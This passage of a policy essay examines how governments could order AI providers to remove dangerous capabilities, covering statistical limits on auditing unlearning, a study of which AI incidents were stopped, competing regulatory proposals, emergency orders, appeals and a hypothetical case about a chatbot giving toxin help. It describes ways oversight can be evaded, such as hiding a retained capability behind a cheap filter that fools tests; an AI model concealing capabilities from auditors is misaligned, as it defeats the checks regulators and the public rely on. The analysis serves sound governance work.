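*a* + e^*ε* × *b* ≥ 1 − *δ*

e^*ε* × *a* + *b* ≥ 1 − *δ*

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024) points out that if *ε* and *δ* are both small, no test can keep both kinds of error low, however much computing power it uses.

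Suppose, again as an illustration, that *ε* = 1, *δ* = 0 and the auditor accepts a false-alarm rate of 5%. The second limit gives

*b* ≥ 1 − 2.718 × 0.05 ≈ 0.864

so one test can tell the unlearned model from a retrained one at most 13.6% of the time. This agrees with a result that Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, proved for the privacy theory behind certified unlearning: a test's chance of success is at most its false-alarm rate times e^*ε*.

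If ten independent tests each reached that maximum, at least one would detect the unlearned model about 77% of the time:

1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.77

But at least one would also accuse a fully compliant provider about 40% of the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If the auditor required stronger evidence to fail a provider on each test, so that only 5% of compliant providers failed at least one of the ten, the tests would detect the unlearned model only about 13% of the time. Most of the apparent benefit of extra tests under the one-failure rule comes from tolerating more false accusations.

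The detection formula in *Governing AI Forgetting* gives much higher figures for the same example, about 65% for one test and more than 99.99% for ten. It uses only the first limit and assumes that the auditor can reach it, although the second limit is much tighter here. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) applies both limits and uses whichever requires more misses. The main analysis by Lin and colleagues also sets false alarms and *δ* to zero, and the second limit then rules out any detection.

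Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that tests on the same model may have related errors. The two limits apply to everything an auditor can learn from one model, including the combined result of many tests. The provider would have to repeat the training and unlearning to produce independent evidence.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, did repeat them, using small models trained on images and on Shakespeare. For each uncertified method, they used 50 runs to calibrate the test and 10 to apply it. Their test gives a minimum value for *ε*, so it can disprove a claim of thorough deletion but can't confirm one. The certified methods produced very low minimums. A method certified only for simpler models had a minimum of 142.5 on a neural network, worse than any uncertified method. Such a test would be a good way to expose a false certificate, but nobody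 is likely to train a large chatbot 60 times for an audit.

The equilibrium figures above are therefore not a sound basis for deciding how many tests a real auditor should run. The argument for announcing still holds because it doesn't depend on the detection formula, but the claim that inspections can decrease would need a new proof using the tighter limit.

### What carries over to the ministry's request

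In the game, *η* requires a list of data to delete, and *ε* requires a distance from a model retrained without that data. The ministry's request includes neither. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) notes that the example questions researchers use to remove a capability need not come from the training data.

Even an *ε* of zero might not satisfy the ministry, because a retrained model might still help with toxins. Conversely, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) argues that a detectable difference from a retrained model doesn't by itself mean that unlearning failed. The paper proposes checking whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model than to the original.

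The ministry could replace *ε* with something it can measure, such as the chance that a given test finds forbidden help. Several of the game's lessons would still apply.

Improving the tests is usually a better investment than raising the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a simpler game, in which a company complies if compliance costs less than its expected loss from breaking the rules. That expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by everything the company would lose if caught. Doubling the chance of detection doubles the expected loss, but doubling the fine raises it by less because the fine is only one of the losses. In the paper's example, an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a fault in a checked control 80% of the time, so the chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and about 69% over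 three. For a chatbot, better testing would often require permission to fine-tune the model, because fine-tuning brought back capabilities that prompts alone had missed.

The ministry also needs to limit false accusations across the whole audit, and punishing a provider for a single failure would conflict with the ministry's own pass mark. The hypothetical specification allows one useful answer per 1,000 forbidden questions. A provider whose true rate was half that would give at least one useful answer in a test of 1,000 questions about 39% of the time. That answer, such as a working toxin recipe, would be a real failure, but the provider would be punished for a failure rate that the ministry had agreed to accept. Fine-tuning tests could also lead to false accusations, because the training may teach the model the capability that the test is meant to reveal.

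The argument for announcing the inspection policy also applies here, if the auditor can be trusted to follow it. The ministry could publish the number of tests, the effort allowed and the penalty without revealing the questions. But it should give far more weight to safety than to its testing budget, or the same reasoning could lead it to announce a weaker audit.

The argument for fewer inspections is much less likely to carry over to chatbots. In the game, a provider can save money only by deleting less thoroughly, which makes it easier to catch. A chatbot's provider can instead leave the capability in the model and add a cheap filter that hides it from ordinary questions, so a provider that removes less may be harder to catch.

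## How a request procedure could be designed

In the inspection game, someone has already made a valid request and the auditor already has the power to fine. A real procedure has to establish both. For the related problem of stopping an AI system, Perez proposes four dimensions, each of which answers a question:

- *Technical affordances*: what can anyone stop, and by what means?
- *Interruption authority*: who may order a stop?
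- *Epistemic triggers*: what evidence justifies it?
- *Epistemic standing*: whose knowledge counts?

Even the red stop button beside an escalator depends on people using it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

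A removal request raises the same questions. It also has to identify the capability, which is the job of the specification.

### Why most harmful AI systems kept running

Perez tested this framework on the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop a coding scheme. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether anything could have stopped it. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

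Perez found no stop in 972 of these, or 80%, and didn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure firms accounted for 209 of the 241 stops, and automatic cut-offs inside the system for the other 32.

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but something needed for it was missing.

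| Type of harm | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, such as deepfakes | 236 | 50 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |

The physical harms are the most relevant to the health ministry. The technology was missing for 51 of them, and 18 of those involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly through self-harm or medical advice. A legal power to demand changes may therefore not be enough for a request about toxins, because the provider also needs a method that works.

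The coding is less reliable than these exact numbers make it look. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez settled disagreements by rules fixed in advance and personally judged those involving physical harm or autonomous systems. The models also sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 deliberately hard incidents on which they had agreed, and five needed correcting. There is no agreement figure for the split between missing authority and missing technology.

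Perez also favours the main result by counting the gap as legal whenever a platform spread harmful AI-generated content, although reliable screening of such content isn't technically feasible either. Leaving out all informational harms barely changes the legal share (270 of 346, or 78%), but the rule also affects some economic and societal harms, so this check doesn't remove the problem. The database also misses harms that nobody reported and is less likely to include stops that worked without drawing attention. The study is good evidence that institutions do most of the stopping in reported cases, but weaker evidence of how often a new law would have helped.

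### Who may ask, and with what evidence

One option is to let the person harmed make the request. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025, does this for intimate images shared without consent. Someone shown in such an image, or their representative, can ask a platform to remove it without first going to court. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the rule.

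A 48-hour removal deadline suits images because the victim can point to the file and the platform can delete it quickly. A provider can't retrain a chatbot that quickly, though it could block one reported way of getting a recipe. A short deadline also encourages platforms to remove material first and check later, which is tolerable for one picture but much less so for an ability that millions of people use.

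Another option is to let many people report a danger but only a few order action. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and gave the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. A procedure for AI could let anyone submit evidence but let only certain bodies, such as a health ministry or a poison-control centre, demand a formal decision.

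Perez finds that existing laws often leave the regulated company to judge whether its own system has become dangerous. To change this for high-risk systems in the EU, Perez proposes that business users get access to the provider's test documents and report serious incidents to the provider and the authority at the same time. If business users submitted credible evidence, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

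A developer's rivals could flood the authority with complaints. It would help if each complaint included evidence that others can reproduce, with the model version, the exact questions, the number of attempts and the results from comparable models. The authority's testers should reproduce the reported behavior before anyone orders a permanent change.

The law also has to specify how serious the threatened harm must be. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), a draft proposal from Anthropic would set the threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This seems reasonable for withdrawing a whole model but is far too high for removing one ability, since a poisoning that killed a family would fall below it.

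### Who decides

On 10 June 2026, two days before the government's order took his company's models offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of AI models. He argued that officials should be able to "block or deter deployment" of any model that the tests showed to be too dangerous, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

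The rules in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that makes the other three worse.

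Under the main option, a government agency could act only if it found one of these problems:

- The developer had not completed or published the required reports or evaluation.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

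The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. Lawmakers could also require it to go to court for any remedy. These limits would reduce political interference but give evaluators great influence. If evaluators missed a danger, the agency might be unable to act even if its own experts had found it.

OpenAI had published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. Its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected Amodei's plan to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The size thresholds partly address this concern because they exempt small companies, but compliance would still cost the largest developers the smallest share of their income.

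Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The next day, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic.

People also disagree about how much of the decision to leave to companies. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI says in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* that "regulation should never come from industry", because regulators must be separate from the companies they regulate. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants neither government nor industry to have full control. She favours an agency with enough technical skill to examine how companies build and test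 their models, along with outside audits and legal liability.

A more radical option gives affected communities a vote. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose an "institutional veto" over military uses of AI research. Universities, funders and professional bodies would agree in advance on what triggers the veto, such as credible evidence that an army plans to use the work. A committee would decide, and representatives of affected communities would have the same voting power as technical experts. The procedure would include a right of appeal and protection from retaliation.

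The proposal responds to a real problem: when many organisations share responsibility, each can leave the decision to another. Its formula for the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

*α*ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

where *n* is the number of organisations and *α* is the chance that each one coordinates. With six organisations and *α* = 0.95, the share is about 13%. With a veto, Sahoo and colleagues simply set it to 100%, so the improvement is an assumption and not a result. They also acknowledge that hostile interests could capture a veto committee.

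A sensible procedure would have an independent agency decide removal requests, but require a panel to approve the list of forbidden and protected tasks. Antidote researchers would be consulted and would also have votes on the panel. The panel should have a deadline so that it can't block a request by never voting.

### Emergency orders

An ordinary decision takes weeks, which is too slow for some dangers. US law gives regulators different powers in such cases. A workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, so the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to act. The environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to 60 days if a lawsuit isn't practicable. The aviation regulator can immediately ground a type of aircraft.

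In March 2019, days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, China, the EU and then the United States grounded the aircraft. The American order took effect immediately, before anyone had established the cause, but it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

Suddenly stopping an AI system can also endanger some of its users. When the Fable and Mythos order took effect, allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". An emergency order could give such users time to finish essential work, unless their access was the danger the order was meant to address.

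Perez would require an emergency order to identify the activity to stop, give reasons and limit the disruption to other users. The order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed again that it was necessary. It would also specify the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that the company has met them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic identified the models and the users to cut off, but it gave no reasons and is not known to have set an expiry date or conditions for resuming. Under Anthropic's framework, an emergency measure would also lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

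The order must also reach everyone who runs the system. Control may be split between the developer, the business using the model and a cloud company, and Perez found no legal instrument that provides for stopping a system at several of these points at once. The order would achieve little if the toxin chatbot's provider blocked a topic on its own website but a cloud company kept selling unrestricted access to the model.

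### The least drastic remedy that works

Once the emergency is under control, the agency has to choose a lasting remedy. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature. The recall was a software update that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars remained in use. A provider can often restrict a hosted chatbot in the same way, by updating a classifier without taking the chatbot offline.

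A regulator that demands too much may have its order blocked in court. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A district court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An agency that withdrew a whole chatbot over its answers about toxins could face the same criticism, particularly if it had never tested a narrower fix.

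The agency could consider remedies in this order:

1. Block the forbidden requests.
2. Limit the capability to verified users.
3. Switch off the affected feature or tool.
4. Require a change to the model's weights, or a new model trained without the material.
5. Withdraw the model.

The agency should choose the mildest remedy that passes the tests in the specification. Without those tests, a provider could always offer a cheap filter as the mildest remedy. The remedies have no fixed order of severity, since switching off a tool that few people use may do less damage than filtering everyone's questions. For open-weight models, whose users can remove filters, the agency may have to start with the fourth remedy.

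### Independent testing

Someone without a stake in the result should check whether the capability has been removed. Under Anthropic's framework, outside evaluators could not have a financial interest in the developer. They would get the developer's uncensored risk reports and access to its most capable models, and could publish criticisms that did not reveal confidential information. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

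This is a good template for checking removal requests, but the framework doesn't list fine-tuning the model among the evaluators' rights. The specification should add this right whenever the provider claims to have removed a capability rather than suppressed it. The agency can announce how many tests it will run, for the reasons given in the inspection game, but should keep the questions secret.

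Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of independent evaluators doesn't yet exist. Government testers could fill the gap, but they would need some separation from the officials who decide on penalties. Toner warns that companies are so eager to launch that any test before release may be rushed. She suggests assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Such tests could also detect a capability that returned after an update.

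### Appeal and publication

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, has one of the more detailed appeal procedures. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system after a defined incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. A federal appeals court could review the case within 60 days. The order would stay in force during this process, and the bill doesn't set an expiry date for the order or conditions for resuming operation.

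An emergency order can reasonably stay in force during an appeal if the danger is imminent. For an ordinary removal request, the agency should have to show why the change can't wait for the appeal to be decided, because a provider that wins can't easily undo expensive retraining. The requester and the users who would lose a legitimate service also need a right to appeal.

A company that wins in court may still face the same restriction under a new order. After the district court blocked the drilling moratorium, the department withdrew it and issued a second one with the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling because the injunction covered only the original order. Deepwater permits fell by about 71%, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A law on removal requests should therefore prevent an agency from reissuing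 a cancelled order without new evidence.

Publication would make such manoeuvres easier to spot. The agency should publish the request, the specification, its reasons, any dissent on the panel and the test scores. It should withhold the secret questions, successful attacks and anything else that would help a poisoner. Anthropic's framework has a redaction rule that would also work for the agency. It lets developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details from their public reports if they describe what kind of information they removed.

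### Expiry and reinstatement

The 737 MAX returned to service in the US about 20 months after the grounding. By then, the aviation regulator had specified the changes every aircraft needed before it could fly again, including new software. Return to service also required new pilot training. The original order set no date for the return, so Boeing couldn't just wait for the ban to end, but the return also didn't depend on finishing the accident investigation.

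Removal requests need both an expiry date and a return condition. The expiry date stops an authority from leaving a temporary restriction in place by neglect, and the return condition stops a provider from waiting out the restriction without fixing anything. For a serious danger, expiry should lead to a new test, and the authority should have to justify any extension.

The authority also needs a deadline for assessing the provider's fix. Otherwise, the provider could meet every published condition and still lose months of business waiting for a decision.

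### Censorship, switching and copied weights

A government that can order toxin recipes removed from a model might use the same power to suppress criticism. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already come close to this. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it and correct the problem with measures "such as model optimization training". If the provider refuses, regulators can suspend the service. Chinese test standards prohibit some political speech, so a duty to retrain can apply to dissent as well as crime.

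Executive Order 14319, the July 2025 US order on "woke AI", is much milder because it covers only federal purchases, but it still lets officials influence what counts as ideologically neutral. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the same administration has recommended that Congress ban the federal government from coercing technology companies to alter content for partisan or ideological reasons, and give Americans a way to seek redress.

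The best protection against abuse is a short statutory list of harms that the agency can't extend. The list should explicitly exclude opinions, criticism of officials and accounts of history. Publishing requests and letting users appeal them would make abuse harder to hide. These safeguards depend on independent courts, so they would do little in a country where the government controls the judges.

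Officials could also show favouritism by restricting one company's model and ignoring an equally capable rival. Just Security describes suspicion that senior American officials pick favourites. Anthropic's framework would hold all covered models of equal capability to the same standards, and a company could challenge unequal treatment in court. An agency that tested several comparable models before acting would have evidence to answer such a challenge.

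Equal treatment also helps with users who switch to a less restricted model. "You're only as safe as the least safe model on the market," Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios. This is a serious objection to restricting a single model when the concern is determined attackers, who will look for the weakest safeguards. It applies less to impulsive users and people who don't know which alternative would work. Restricting one popular product can therefore prevent some harm, but the agency should estimate how much before it accepts large burdens on everyone else.

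Published weights are the hardest case, because nobody can recall the copies and further training can make a copy hard to recognise. The agency could require large download sites to remove the original file and known identical copies, much as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does for images, but this would only slow the spread. The main safeguard has to come before publication, when evaluators can fine-tune the model and check whether the capability returns. If it does, the developer can still keep the weights private.

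### The health ministry's request

No country is known to have an agency with all these powers, so the following case is hypothetical. It uses the ministry's specification from earlier, including its 60-day deadline and two-year expiry.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The ministry files its specification with 40 confidential conversations in which the chatbot gave useful help with preparing toxins |
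| 10 | Agency testers reproduce 31 of the 40 results and put the same questions to three rival chatbots |
| 12 | One answer contains a complete preparation route, so the agency orders the provider to block questions about preparing that toxin for 30 days |
| 40 | The panel approves the lists of forbidden and protected tasks; the agency publishes its decision, keeps the block in place until the provider passes, and the provider accepts |
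| 100 | The provider's deadline expires, and an evaluator chosen at random begins testing |
| 120 | The evaluator reports; the agency publishes the scores and lifts the emergency block if the provider has passed |

The agency would probably accept a classifier for now and ask the provider to filter the training data for its next model. Verified poison-control centres would keep access throughout, including during the emergency block. If any of the three rival models had also failed, the agency would open a case against its provider and apply the same pass marks.

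The specification allows one useful answer per 1,000 forbidden questions, but a 1,000-question test could easily fail a compliant provider. The evaluator could ask 10,000 questions and fail the provider if the chatbot gave more than ten useful answers. If the questions were independent and random, a provider with half the permitted failure rate would fail the test about 1% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate would pass about 1% of the time. Two chemists would separately spend 40 hours each looking for a complete route.

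If the chemists found one, the provider would fail even with a perfect score on the 10,000 questions. The agency would keep the narrow block in place but wouldn't need to withdraw the chatbot. The provider would repair the classifier and take another test with new questions, and the agency would have a fixed time to assess the result.

The antidote researchers might still have grounds for appeal. The chatbot could meet the specification by refusing only 30 of 1,000 permitted questions overall, yet refuse nearly all of the few about making antidotes. In that case, the agency could set a separate limit for those questions and require the provider to adjust the classifier, without waiting two years for the order to expire.
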